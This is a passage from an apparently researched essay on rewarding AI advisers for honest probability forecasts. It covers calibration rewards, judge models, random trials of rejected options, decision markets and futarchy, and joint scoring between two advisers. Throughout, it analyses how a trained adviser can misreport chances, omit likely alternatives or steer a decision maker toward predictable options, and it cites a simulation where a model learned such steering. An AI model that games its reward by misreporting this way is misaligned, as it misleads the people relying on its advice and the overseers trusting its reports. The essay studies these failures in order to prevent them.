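When only one answer can be right, Puri and colleagues also withhold part of the reward if the stated probabilities add up to more than 1. This never penalizes an adviser with consistent beliefs, and it rules out the contradictory confidence that Damani's team had seen in RLCR. But the penalty applies only when the total exceeds 1, so it did not help with the factual questions, where honest probabilities would have added up to far less than 1.

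The same rule would force an adviser to lie if several options could succeed, because the reports must add up to 1. If two repairs have a 0.8 and a 0.6 chance of success, the best reports the adviser can give are 0.6 and 0.4, both false. Puri and colleagues don't apply the rule in such cases, but the model may follow it anyway. In one patient's case, where the answer key accepts nine diagnoses, the model gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20, which add up to 1. Of the three, only pneumonia and tuberculosis were on the key.

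*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) requires the probabilities to add up to 1. For questions with too many possible answers to list, the paper adds "None of the above", which can take up the remaining probability. Without that option, an adviser who put the chance of being the fault at 0.5 for the sensor, 0.25 for the heat exchanger and 0.25 for everything else would have to inflate the first two numbers.

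An experiment tested the two requirements by changing only the model's instructions. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, dropping the requirement that confidences add up to 1 raised the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.14 to 0.22. On open questions, dropping "None of the above" raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.13. The effects were larger for a small model, Qwen3-4B, whose gap on open questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50 without "None of the above".

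The advantage of stating a full distribution persisted after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B had a Brier loss of 0.23 when it gave a full distribution and 0.34 when it gave only its confidence in one answer, with almost the same accuracy. On olympiad maths problems, however, asking for a distribution lowered accuracy from 73% to 67% before training, perhaps because a step-by-step solution leads to one result and suggests no plausible alternatives. Training reversed this drop in accuracy.

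Wang and colleagues use the RLCR reward, which scores only the answer with the highest probability. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 must assign the other 0.5 somewhere, but it gets the same reward however it divides that amount among the alternatives. Considering the alternatives still made the model's confidence in its top answer more realistic.

### What the adviser leaves off the list

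An adviser can also mislead by choosing which alternatives to mention. In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) designed a score for lists of the k most likely answers when exactly one answer in a known set is right. The score divides the unassigned probability equally among the unlisted answers, then applies an ordinary scoring rule, such as the Brier score, to the completed distribution.

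Making an honest list longer never worsens its expected score. Under the Brier score, adding a serious alternative improves the expected score, but adding unlikely answers barely changes it. Suppose five answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. On Brier's doubled scale, the expected loss is 0.6875 for an honest list of one, 0.5867 for a list of two and 0.5862 for all five.

But it can reward a misleading omission if used naively. Suppose four faults have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the adviser may list two. An honest list of the two most likely, at 0.5 and 0.2, has an expected loss of 0.665. If the adviser instead lists the first and last, at 0.5 and 0.1, the score splits the remaining 0.4 equally between the unlisted faults. That matches their true probabilities of 0.2 each, so the expected loss falls to 0.66. Both stated probabilities are honest, but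 the adviser has left out two faults that are more likely than the second one it listed.

Resin's remedy relies on such a list being detectably wrong, because its probabilities imply that the unlisted faults are, on average, more likely than the least likely listed fault. The score drops that listed fault, completes the distribution again and adds a penalty. An honest list of the most likely answers then has a strictly better expected score than any other list of the same length.

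### Scoring a fixed set of options directly

None of this is necessary if the options are known in advance, as in a multiple-choice exam, because the developer can read the model's probability for every option and score them all.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, scored every option with four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The model writes its reasoning, and the developer then reads the probability it gives to each option's letter. Training improves the Brier score of that whole distribution, so it acts directly on the final token. In the experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, the model had put nearly all the probability for that token on the option its reasoning had reached.

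On difficult exam questions with up to ten options, models trained on the Brier score had a doubled Brier loss 0.07 to 0.08 lower than models trained by reinforcement learning on correctness, even after the researchers corrected every model's overall confidence level. Their accuracy was also 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points higher. Before that correction, the models trained on correctness gave at least 99% confidence to more than 60% of their wrong answers, compared with about 1% or less for those trained on the Brier score. A control reward that used the same probabilities but wasn't a proper score also led to overconfidence, so a reward that covers every option still needs a suitable formula.

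It also matters whether the developer scores each response or the average over many responses. Suppose an honest forecast is 0.5 for each of two options, but the model is certain of one option in half its responses and certain of the other in the rest. The average is correct, but a user who sees one response gets a badly wrong forecast. Gao and colleagues therefore score each response separately. They compared the two methods on questions that 100 people had labelled and often disagreed about, so that the right probability for every option was known. Scoring each response separately brought the model's distribution closer to the people's answers than scoring the average did.

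When the smallest model checked proposed answers to maths problems, the method made it better at ranking its judgements by reliability but lowered its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Such a task has only two options, so the second probability is always one minus the first and gives no separate information about the alternative.

When the labels are known, *Narrow Decision Models* prefers direct scoring to the c − p reward for the sampled option, because direct scoring has the same average effect without the sampling noise. In practice the difference may be small. *SanSi* (2026) trained a model to choose among listed options, comparing ordinary supervised training with reinforcement learning on a c − p type of reward. Over three runs, supervised training averaged 72.0% accuracy with a calibration gap of 0.09, and reinforcement learning averaged 71.7% with a gap of 0.08.

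### Replacing the answer key with a model

Most advice has no answer key, but another model can judge any option the adviser mentions. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built such a judge from a 27-billion-parameter model. Given a maths problem and a response, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers, then used the adjusted probabilities as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B.

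Training with rewards from a judge raised accuracy on a standard set of maths problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using the real answer key and 72.8% using random rewards. The researchers did only one training run per reward, and their own company built the judge. The result shows that a judge can replace an answer key when a model is learning to give better answers, but the researchers didn't train the model to state probabilities.

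If a developer used the judge to score stated probabilities, the adviser's loss would be (q − J)², where q is the adviser's stated probability and J is the judge's. The adviser would do best by reporting the J it expects, even if its own estimate differs. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on hard problems, the judge's average probability was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17. If an adviser correctly estimated that an answer had a 0.17 chance of being right and the judge's probability was 0.28, reporting 0.17 would give a loss of about 0.012, while reporting 0.28 would give no loss.

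Calibrating the judge doesn't fully solve this. Suppose again that half the rejected repairs have a 0.1 chance of working and half have a 0.4 chance. A judge that gives each repair 0.25 is calibrated, but an adviser that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest reward by reporting 0.25 every time. The adviser would therefore learn to withhold the knowledge that made its advice useful.

A judge's calibration may also not carry over to new material. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated answers above 0.9, between 87% and 94% of them were right in maths, general knowledge and instruction following, but only about 75% were right in programming and graduate-level science. The judge read programs without running them, so it could miss a rare case that made one fail. Refitting it on 100 labelled programs reduced its calibration gap in programming from 0.14 to 0.09.

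Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* with a model that decided which of another model's answers to release. They calibrated it on one set of trivia questions. On new questions from that set, it released more answers than a simpler filter (31% vs. 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% vs. 23%). On a different set of factual questions, its decisions scored worse than releasing nothing.

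This is a particular danger for rejected options. A developer who sees only the outcomes of recommended repairs can calibrate a judge only on those repairs, which probably work more often than the rejected ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge became overconfident after the same kind of shift, from answers of mixed difficulty to a set in which 83% were wrong. They propose correcting the overconfidence by labelling about a hundred of the hard answers. For boiler repairs, that would mean trying some of the rejected ones.

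## Does sometimes taking a rejected option restore the incentive?

A decision maker who sometimes tries a rejected option can give the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Chen and colleagues proved that two conditions are enough. The decision rule must have *full support*, meaning that every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen, whatever the adviser reports. The decision maker must also divide the adviser's score by the probability that the rule gave to the chosen option.

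The proof is one line of arithmetic. Let R be the probability that the decision maker takes an option, and let s be the score the adviser would expect for its forecast if somebody tried that option. The adviser's expected payment is the sum, over all the options, of

R × (s / R) = s

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total as if somebody tried every option and scored every forecast. If the score is strictly proper, any false forecast makes that total worse. Steering the decision doesn't help, because the total is the same whichever option the decision maker favours. This is inverse-probability weighting, which is also the idea behind the c − p training reward, although there the randomness came from the model's own sampling.

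Chen and her co-authors compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, students will neglect the others. Students have a reason to work on every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those marked less often.

The earlier case of two traders who disagree only about an untried option showed that full support is also necessary in a market. With a single adviser, there is a small exception. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25 whether the option succeeds or fails, so the decision maker can score the forecast without trying the option. This doesn't work for a forecast of 0.49, because its loss depends on the outcome. Chen and colleagues proved that a tiny change to the report always removes such exceptions and brings back the need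 to try every option.

### Trying repair B one time in twenty

Suppose the decision maker takes the repair with the higher reported chance 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. If the adviser ranks A first, the decision maker multiplies the Brier loss on A by about 1.05 and the loss on B by 20. The table compares an honest forecast for B with a false one.

| Adviser's loss on B | Honest report (0.25) | False report (0.05) |
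|---|---|---|
| B tried and works (1.25% of decisions) | 11.25 | 18.05 |
| B tried and fails (3.75% of decisions) | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| B not tried (95% of decisions) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |

The false report lowers the adviser's average reward by 0.04, the same amount as if somebody tried B every time. Sometimes taking the rejected option lowers the decision maker's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4875.

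The adviser no longer benefits from talking down A. If it reports 0.2 for A, so that the decision maker usually takes B, its total expected loss rises from 0.4375 to 0.5275. This result depends on dividing the scores by the probabilities. If the decision maker took B 5% of the time but skipped that division, the same lie would lower the adviser's expected loss from about 0.247 to 0.195.

The incentive consists of rare, large losses, which become rarer and larger as the decision maker explores less. The variance of the difference between the two reports' losses is about 0.032 divided by the chance of trying B. The last column below shows how many decisions are needed for the honest report's average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from noise.

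| Chance of trying B | Success probability given up | Honest adviser's loss if B works | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0125 | 11.25 | about 1,600 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 56.25 | about 7,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 562.5 | about 79,000 |

In every row, the decision maker tries B about 79 times and gives up about 20 successful repairs before reaching the threshold. Exploring less often therefore reduces the average number of successful repairs given up per decision, but not the total given up to gather the evidence. The figures are optimistic for training because they compare both reports on the same decisions, whereas a model gets a loss only for the report it made.

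Capping such large losses, which a developer might do to keep training stable, can remove the incentive. If no loss on B could exceed 5, an honest adviser and one that reported zero would both lose 5 when B worked. When B failed, the honest adviser would lose 1.25 and the other would lose nothing, so zero would be the best report.

For markets, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, apply the multiplication to the payout of a tradable share. If the decision maker has a 5% chance of trying B, a share in B pays $20 if B is taken and works, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks B has a 0.25 chance of working values the share at 0.05 × 0.25 × $20 = $0.25, so its price can be read as a forecast. Traders pay for their shares in advance, which covers their largest possible loss. Their expected profit is the same as under the scoring version, but they usually lose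 what they paid for shares in the rejected options and occasionally win a large sum.

### What learning agents do under such a rule

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested this remedy on simulated agents that learn from their scores. In each round, a decision maker chose between two urns, hoping to get one in which two thirds of the balls were red rather than one third. The agents took turns changing the forecasts for both urns, each after seeing the current forecasts and the colour of one ball. The decision maker took the urn with the higher final forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It rewarded each agent for how much it had improved the logarithmic score of the forecast for the chosen urn, divided by the probability of choosing that urn.

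With 3 to 15 agents, the final forecasts came very close to the correct probabilities given all the balls. They were about as accurate as those of a single agent that saw every ball. The decision maker won somewhat less often than an ideal one would have, because in 10% of rounds it took the urn it thought was worse.

When the decision maker always took the urn with the higher forecast, a single agent still learned to report honestly in most runs, although it could have earned more by lying. In other runs, an agent that had seen a red ball from one urn understated the other urn's chance, to steer the decision maker to the urn it knew something about. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that this lie is hard to learn in small steps, because understating a chance by too little to change the decision lowers the agent's reward. With three agents, the first overstated both urns' chances and the later ones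 corrected the forecasts. The final forecasts were accurate, but the first agent collected far more than its share of the reward.

These agents had only twelve parameters each, so they are weak evidence about language models. They show that random trials can teach honest forecasts through the same kind of policy-gradient training that developers use, and that a learner may fail to find a lie that would increase its reward.

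### Options nobody should try

Random trials are a poor remedy when a rejected option could do serious harm. Suppose the homeowner could also disable the boiler's safety cut-out, which would cause $1 million of damage. Taking that option once in a thousand decisions would cost $1,000 per decision on average, as much as a working boiler is worth in the earlier example.

A sensible decision maker would rule this option out and accept that nothing rewards honesty about it. But someone other than the adviser has to draw up the list of forbidden options, and the adviser's report must not determine what is on it. If it did, an adviser that wanted to get rid of B could claim that cleaning the heat exchanger risks a gas leak. The decision maker would then never try B, so the rule would no longer have full support and the claim would go untested.

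The adviser must also expect the decision maker to carry out the random trials. After reading the reports, the decision maker believes that A is better and is tempted to take it every time, so Chen and colleagues call the commitment "possibly noncredible." The adviser doesn't need to know the exact probabilities. It only has to trust that every option has some chance and that the decision maker will divide the reward by the right probability. The decision maker can therefore set the probabilities after reading the reports. Developers can make the commitment more easily than a homeowner can, because software can draw the random number and a model in training responds to the rewards it actually receives.

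Dividing losses by the wrong probability brings back the incentive to steer. Suppose the decision maker tries the lower-ranked repair 1% of the time but computes the scores as if the rate were 5%. Losses on that repair then count for a fifth of what they should. An adviser can lower its expected loss from about 0.298 to 0.259 by reporting 0.24 for A and the true 0.25 for B, which leads the decision maker to take the worse repair almost every time.

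### An adviser who doesn't know what the decision maker wants

Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote *Decision Scoring Rules* with Conitzer, has suggested a way to get the benefit of random trials without choosing at random or taking inferior options. If the adviser doesn't know the decision maker's utility function, it can't be sure which option the decision maker will take, so it has a reason to be honest about all of them.

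Suppose repair A costs $400 and repair B costs $40, and the adviser thinks a working boiler is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $2,000 to the homeowner. The true chances of success are still 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

| Value of a working boiler | Average net value of A | Average net value of B | Better repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $210 | B |
| $2,000 | $600 | $460 | A |

The adviser reports both chances, the homeowner works out which repair is worth more, and the adviser buys shares in the result at rising prices, as in the scheme for rewarding a single adviser. An honest adviser's expected reward is the square of the chosen repair's net value. If the adviser falsely reports 0.05 for B, a homeowner with the $1,000 boiler values B at $10 and takes A. With net values measured in thousands of dollars, the adviser's expected reward falls from 0.21², or about 0.044, to 0.1²,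 or 0.01. With the $2,000 boiler, the homeowner takes A either way and the reward doesn't change. On average, the lie lowers the adviser's expected reward by about 0.017.

In general, no report earns more than an honest one under this reward, whatever the homeowner's values are. A false forecast for B earns less whenever those values would lead the homeowner to take B, so honesty about B is strictly best if the adviser considers such values possible. Uncertainty about the homeowner's values can also give the adviser a reason to report the chance of a particular harm honestly. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, two forecasts with the same expected utility earn the same reward, but an adviser who doesn't know how much the homeowner dislikes damage can't tell which forecasts have the same expected utility.

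The incentive disappears for options that no plausible decision maker would take. Oesterheld's example is a choice between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A forecaster knows that nobody will pick the mud, so it has little reason to think about what eating mud would be like. Similarly, an adviser has no incentive to be accurate about a repair that is both more expensive and less likely to work than another repair.

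How uncertain a language model would be depends on its training and on what the user tells it. A user who mentions a tight budget has already revealed a lot. If the developer always rewards a working boiler and ignores the price, the model can learn that the repair with the highest chance of success will always be chosen, which removes its incentive to be honest about the others. The developer could instead vary the value of a working boiler between training cases and reveal it only after the model has reported. Someone would still have to measure how good the outcome was to determine the reward.

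### The dispute over futarchy

An honest forecast can still give a decision maker the wrong probability. Suppose an inspection just before the repair always reveals whether cleaning the heat exchanger (option B) would work, and the homeowner chooses B only if it would. Then 100% of the boilers whose owners choose B run afterwards, but only 25% would run if every owner chose B. The 100% is B's chance of success *conditional* on being chosen, and the 25% is the chance of success that choosing B would *cause*. A decision maker without the inspection's result needs the 25%, but a bet that is void unless the homeowner takes B pays according to the 100%.

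This difference is central to a dispute over *futarchy*, Hanson's name for government by decision markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight returns to the markets on whether Tesla's board should fire Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better for the share price, but have also heard a rumour that Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, hates Musk and might wreck the company to destroy his wealth. If the board fired Musk, the rumour would look more credible, so traders would expect a low share price. Market prices would therefore favour keeping Musk, even though firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had earlier used the 2016 American presidential election to show how a society that follows such markets could make the wrong choice.

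Letting the market make the decision removes Denholm's motives, but Dynomight argues that it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads. A contract that pays a dollar for heads is then worth 40 cents. If a laser scan first measures the coin and the bet goes ahead only when the chance of heads is above 50%, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the buyer gets a refund if the coin is bad. A market works like a less accurate scanner. A trader who expects others to know something about the coin should pay extra, since the bet is more likely to go ahead if the coin is good. Dynomight thinks the effect in a market would be smaller, probably less than ten cents on a contract worth 40.

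Changing the payouts can't fix this if the market still cancels every bet below some price. Dynomight's proof compares two beliefs a trader could hold about an option. They are the same for cases where the bets go ahead but differ on how the option would have turned out when the market cancels them. Every payout formula gives the trader the same expected return under both beliefs, even though the two beliefs imply different overall chances of success. Othman and Sandholm's argument about two advisers has the same form, with the rejected option in place of the cancelled cases.

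One reader replied that the bias affects the prices of unlikely options more than the choice of the best one. Suppose a market compares cancer treatments, and amputating the left leg is best only if certain tests give a particular result, which has a 1% chance. Traders can safely overpay for the amputation contract while it is unlikely to win, because they will probably get a refund. If the price rose so far that the amputation might go ahead without that test result, they would sell. But this still leaves inaccurate prices for the options that lose, and those prices matter most for honesty about alternatives.

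In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that conditional and causal forecasts differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. In his example, a board knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The price conditional on keeping the executive is higher, although on the traders' information the company would be worth more on average without the executive. Hanson designed this example as a worst case. When he varied the relation between the company's values with and without the executive, the higher price rarely indicated the wrong choice.

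In his reply to the coin experiment, Hanson suggests holding the market just before the decision and admitting insiders. He also suggests letting the market make the decision itself. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market at every possible moment, with waiting as an additional option. In the coin experiment, traders would choose each day between coin A, coin B and deciding later. That removes the bias from news that arrives after trading, but it is less clear that it removes the bias Dynomight describes within the market, where the news is what other traders know.

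Both sides agree that random decisions can reveal causal effects, because a coin toss doesn't depend on hidden information. Hanson suggests rolling two dice before a decision and, if both show one, tossing a coin to decide. The prices of bets that count only when the coin is tossed would be causal forecasts. He also proposes a less demanding version, in which a government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. This gives good forecasts of what happens without a change, but the forecasts for adopting one can still be biased. A reader asked whether this works only if the bets are conditional on the decision being random.

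Suppose that in the boiler example a coin toss replaces the inspection in 5% of cases, and bets on B count whenever the homeowner takes B. About 93% of the boilers whose owners take B then run, compared with 100% without the coin toss, so the price is still far from B's true success rate of 25%. If the bets count only after a coin toss, the price should be 25%.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer while using every trial, but only if the decision maker divides by the probability the chosen action had when it made the choice. Here the homeowner takes B with probability 0.975 after a good inspection and 0.025 after a bad one, so each trial of B after a bad inspection has to count 40 times. Dividing by B's overall probability of about 0.26 would leave the forecast at 93%. The same correction matters for a model that learns from repair records. If technicians clean heat exchangers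 only when cleaning looks promising, the records make cleaning look better than it is.

Bets that count only after a rare coin toss also tie up traders' money for months and usually return it with no profit. A supplier that gains whenever the decision maker picks its product can push up the price of bets on that product and will seldom lose money by doing so. Larger payouts restore the expected penalty, but traders then need enough money to cover much larger losses.

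### Telling which of two advisers knows more

Even where nobody can try the rejected option, we may still be able to learn who gives better advice. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision maker, such as a government, and a rival adviser, such as the opposition. Each round, both name an option, but the public sees only the result of the decision maker's choice. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, and the public wants to find out which.

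If the decision maker and the adviser each name the option they think is best, the public can't tell from the record which of them is better informed. In Babichenko's example, a safe option is worth 2 and a risky one is worth either 1 or 3. In a third of the rounds both name the safe option, in another third both name the risky one, and in the rest the decision maker takes the safe option while the adviser recommends the risky one. The risky option would have been worth 3 in 80% of these disagreements if the adviser is better informed, but in only 40% if the decision maker is. Nobody takes the risky option in those rounds, so the public sees the same record in both cases.

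The public can tell them apart if both care only about winning the comparison and choose at the same time. With two options, the decision maker gains points equal to the value of the result when the choices match and loses the same number when they differ. It wins if its average score is zero or more. It can't always take the same option, because the adviser would name the other one. It has to mix its choices in proportions that depend on what the options are worth, and an adviser who knows more about those values can exploit a wrong mixture. A decision maker who knows everything the adviser knows can always break even and so win.

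This test leads to poor decisions. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, the decision maker takes the better option only 10% of the time, because a mismatch on that option loses nine times as many points. The average result is 1.8 instead of a possible 9. Babichenko proved that, with two options, no test that averages a score over the rounds can both find the better-informed party and guarantee the decision maker more than a coin toss would, which is half of the achievable value.

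Oppositions usually respond to a government after it has acted, and no averaging test works in general if one party sees the other's choice first. A test does work when one option is safe, the other is risky, and the adviser speaks first. The public can then count only the rounds in which the decision maker takes the risky option, and check whether the adviser's recommendation was better or worse than the alternative. If the decision maker moves first, this test fails because an adviser who knows that the safe choice was a mistake can't prove it.

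More flexible tests avoid some of these drawbacks. The public can run the matching game only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the others. The share of rounds spent on the game shrinks toward zero, so the public loses almost no value in the long run, and it can still identify the better-informed party with a probability as close to one as it likes. The public can also ask both parties to forecast the result of the chosen option and compare their squared errors. The better-informed party wins that contest without any random trials, but what the parties say about the rejected option doesn't affect who wins.

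## Can a second model make false reports about alternatives costly?

A second adviser can remove the first adviser's incentive to understate how good the better option is. This doesn't require random trials or measuring how good the outcome was. But an adviser usually still faces no penalty for a false report about a rejected option, unless the decision maker also changes how it chooses.

Hudson proves this for a scheme called joint scoring. Two advisers separately forecast the outcome of every option. If they disagree about an option, the decision maker goes by the more favourable forecast, and it takes the option that then looks best. Each adviser earns its own score for the chosen option minus the other adviser's score. (With more than two advisers, each earns its own score minus the average of the others'.)

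The table applies this to the running example, using the Brier score with its sign reversed. The second adviser's expected reward is always the opposite of the first's.

| First adviser reports | Second adviser reports | Decision maker takes | First adviser's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.25 | A 0.5, B 0.25 | A | 0 |
| A 0.2, B 0.25 | A 0.5, B 0.25 | A | −0.09 |
| A 0.5, B 0.6 | A 0.5, B 0.25 | B | −0.12 |
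| A 0.2, B 0.25 | A 0.2, B 0.25 | B | 0 |
| A 0.5, B 0.05 | A 0.5, B 0.25 | A | 0 |

When the first adviser worked alone, reporting 0.2 for A led the decision maker to take B, whose outcome is easier to predict. With a second adviser, the second adviser's honest forecast still ranks A first, and the first adviser loses 0.09 in expectation for its worse forecast. Getting B taken wouldn't help the first adviser either, because an easier prediction improves both advisers' scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

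The two advisers could both lie about A, as in the fourth row, and expect the same reward as if both were honest. But either could then gain 0.09 by switching to the honest report.

### Why the best option gets an honest forecast

Hudson's proof concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where neither adviser can gain by changing only its own reports. The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities.

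In any equilibrium, each adviser's expected reward is zero. Their rewards add up to zero, so if one adviser had a positive expected reward, the other would have a negative one and could raise it to zero by copying the first adviser's forecasts.

Suppose some option looks better than A really is, for example because both advisers report 0.6 for B. The decision maker then takes B. If either adviser switched to the honest 0.25, the decision maker would still take B because of the other's 0.6, and the honest adviser would expect to gain 0.12. The original reports are therefore not an equilibrium, since in an equilibrium neither adviser can expect to gain by switching.

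If one adviser instead understates A's chance, the other can get A taken by reporting 0.5 for it, since no other option looks better than A really is. That adviser will then have the better forecast, so this isn't an equilibrium either. In every equilibrium, therefore, the decision maker takes A and both advisers report its chance honestly.

The proof relies on the decision maker believing the more favourable forecast. If it believed the less favourable one, both advisers could report 0.2 for A, and the decision maker would choose B. Neither adviser could change that choice by correcting only its own report.

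People may find it hard to stick to this rule, because it ignores half of what the advisers say whenever they disagree. Hudson shows that two other rules also work. The decision maker can pick one adviser at random and follow its forecasts. It can also average the forecasts, provided there are two advisers and it maximises expected utility. Averaging works because either adviser can offset the other's understatement with a slightly smaller overstatement and still be the more accurate of the two. With three or more advisers, one may not be able to outweigh the rest. In the preprint, Hudson proves that averaging still works for larger groups if the advisers can coordinate, because all the others can then act together to expose a liar.

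In a hospital example, some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Under the Brier score, a lone adviser expects a loss of 0.09 if the hospital withholds the care and 0.16 if it provides it, so the adviser does best by claiming that the care would make death more likely. If it claimed a 95% chance of death with the care and a second adviser honestly reported 20%, the hospital would provide the care, and the first adviser's expected loss would be 0.56 higher than the second's.

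Hudson also proved that no other kind of symmetric rule achieves this for every consistent set of preferences the decision maker might have. The rule must give each adviser its own score minus the average of the others' scores, possibly plus a term that depends only on the others' forecasts. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric rules, such as selling a single adviser shares in the outcome.

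### What the advisers can still get away with

Joint scoring gives each adviser a strict incentive to forecast everything about the chosen option's outcome honestly. In the earlier boiler example, a single adviser could report a 40% chance of damage as 1% and lose nothing. Against an honest rival, an adviser who made that false forecast would lose by about 0.91 on Brier's doubled scale.

Advisers have only a weak incentive to be honest about rejected options. In the last row of the first table, the first adviser reports 0.05 for B and loses nothing, because nobody tries B. Its rival doesn't gain by being honest either.

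Under the Brier score, the advisers can report anything below 0.5 for B without a rival gaining from a challenge. A rival could gain from a bad enough forecast by getting somebody to test B, but it would have to make B look better than A by reporting slightly more than 0.5 for B. That forecast is wrong too, and adds about 0.0625 to the rival's expected Brier loss. The rival gains only if the first adviser's forecast for B is even further from the truth. But a report of 0.05 adds only 0.04 to the first adviser's expected loss, and even a report of zero adds only 0.0625.

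In general, this limit lets the forecast for a rejected option be wrong by as much as the gap between that option's chance of success and the best option's. If B's true chance were 0.4, the gap would be 0.1, and any report below 0.3 would invite a challenge. The limit therefore keeps forecast errors small for alternatives that are nearly as good as the chosen option, but allows large errors for clearly worse ones. This is a serious weakness when the worse option is much cheaper, as repair B was for the homeowner.

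Hudson notes that the limit also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises near-zero forecasts of events that can happen much more heavily. In the running example, it would rule out reports for B below about 0.08, including the false 0.05.

Forecasting every option is impractical when there are thousands, and vague options give the adviser some room to steer again. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, an adviser can still influence what they order there. Hudson proposes dividing a detailed list in half, asking for forecasts of what will happen if the diner chooses from each half, and repeating this with the better half. A thousand options take about ten comparisons. One comparison is enough if a separate adviser predicts the final choice and that option is compared with all the others together. Both methods find the best option, but the diner gets forecasts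 for groups of meals and learns little about any particular meal they rejected.

### Testing what the advisers disagree about

A different decision rule can make honesty about every option strictly best. Suppose the decision maker takes an option the advisers disagree about whenever there is one, and otherwise takes the best-looking option. If one adviser reports 0.05 for B and the other reports 0.25, the decision maker tries B and the first adviser expects to lose 0.04. If both report 0.05, either can gain 0.04 by switching to 0.25. In the only equilibrium, both are honest about everything. They then agree, so the decision maker takes A and loses nothing by having threatened to try B.

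The drawback is that the smallest error can lead to a terrible decision. If the advisers agree about every repair but their forecasts for disabling the boiler's safety cut-out differ by a thousandth, the homeowner has to disable it. Hudson points out that any noise in the forecasts makes the choice effectively random.

A safer approach is to randomise only among options the decision maker would accept. A lone adviser could get an option excluded by lying about it, but a second adviser can prevent that.

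Suppose the homeowner takes the best-looking repair 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, they try a different repair that at least one adviser gives a 0.2 or higher chance of working. If one adviser reports 0.05 for B and the other reports 0.25, B stays on the list of acceptable repairs. The first adviser then expects to lose 0.04 whenever the homeowner tries B, or 0.002 per decision. If both report 0.05, B drops off the list, but either adviser can put it back with an honest report and expect to gain 0.002. Disabling the safety cut-out stays off the list because an adviser that exaggerated its chance of working would lose to an honest rival.

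Hudson proves that this works for any rule that uses the more favourable forecasts and meets three conditions:

- Improving the forecast for an option never removes that option from the list.
- Worsening the forecast for an option never removes a different one.
- If an option is off the list both before and after its forecast changes, the other options' probabilities stay the same.

In every equilibrium, the advisers are then honest about all the options on the list, and the decision maker chooses with the same probabilities as if it knew the truth. It doesn't have to divide the scores by those probabilities, as it would with a single adviser, because competition between the advisers removes the incentive to steer its choice. Without that division, however, the incentive to be honest about B is only a twentieth as strong as if somebody always tried B. And the decision maker learns only that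 the options left off the list aren't good enough, which may leave out something important if one of them is very cheap.

### Training a model against a copy of itself

Training doesn't necessarily reach an equilibrium. Suppose both advisers report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, so the decision maker takes B. Either could gain by reporting 0.5 for A, but raising its report from 0.2 to 0.21 changes nothing, because the decision maker still takes B and nobody scores the forecast for A. A model that learns in small steps could therefore get stuck at these reports.

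Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences received the model's forecasts and was more likely to take actions with higher expected utility. Hudson trained the model with the logarithmic score and let it learn from how its forecasts affected the choice, so that it could discover how to steer the decision maker.

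Without a competitor, the model learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. This made its forecasts for the actions taken more accurate than those of any other model. But its average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off early. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action, the more the model gained by keeping the decision maker away from it, and the less it learned about that action.

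With joint scoring, both utility and accuracy across all actions kept improving. Hudson tried two versions. In one, the model competed against an identical copy. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. The two versions worked about equally well.

A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy had about the same effect as blocking the model from learning through its influence on the choice, because identical forecasts always get identical scores and the model's reward therefore doesn't depend on which action the decision maker takes. Competing against a slightly different forecast removed the steering faster and more completely than blocking did. In the published paper, Hudson suggests that small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster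 a reason to get the decision maker to try neglected actions. The preprint suggests instead that the decision maker took a wider range of actions during training.

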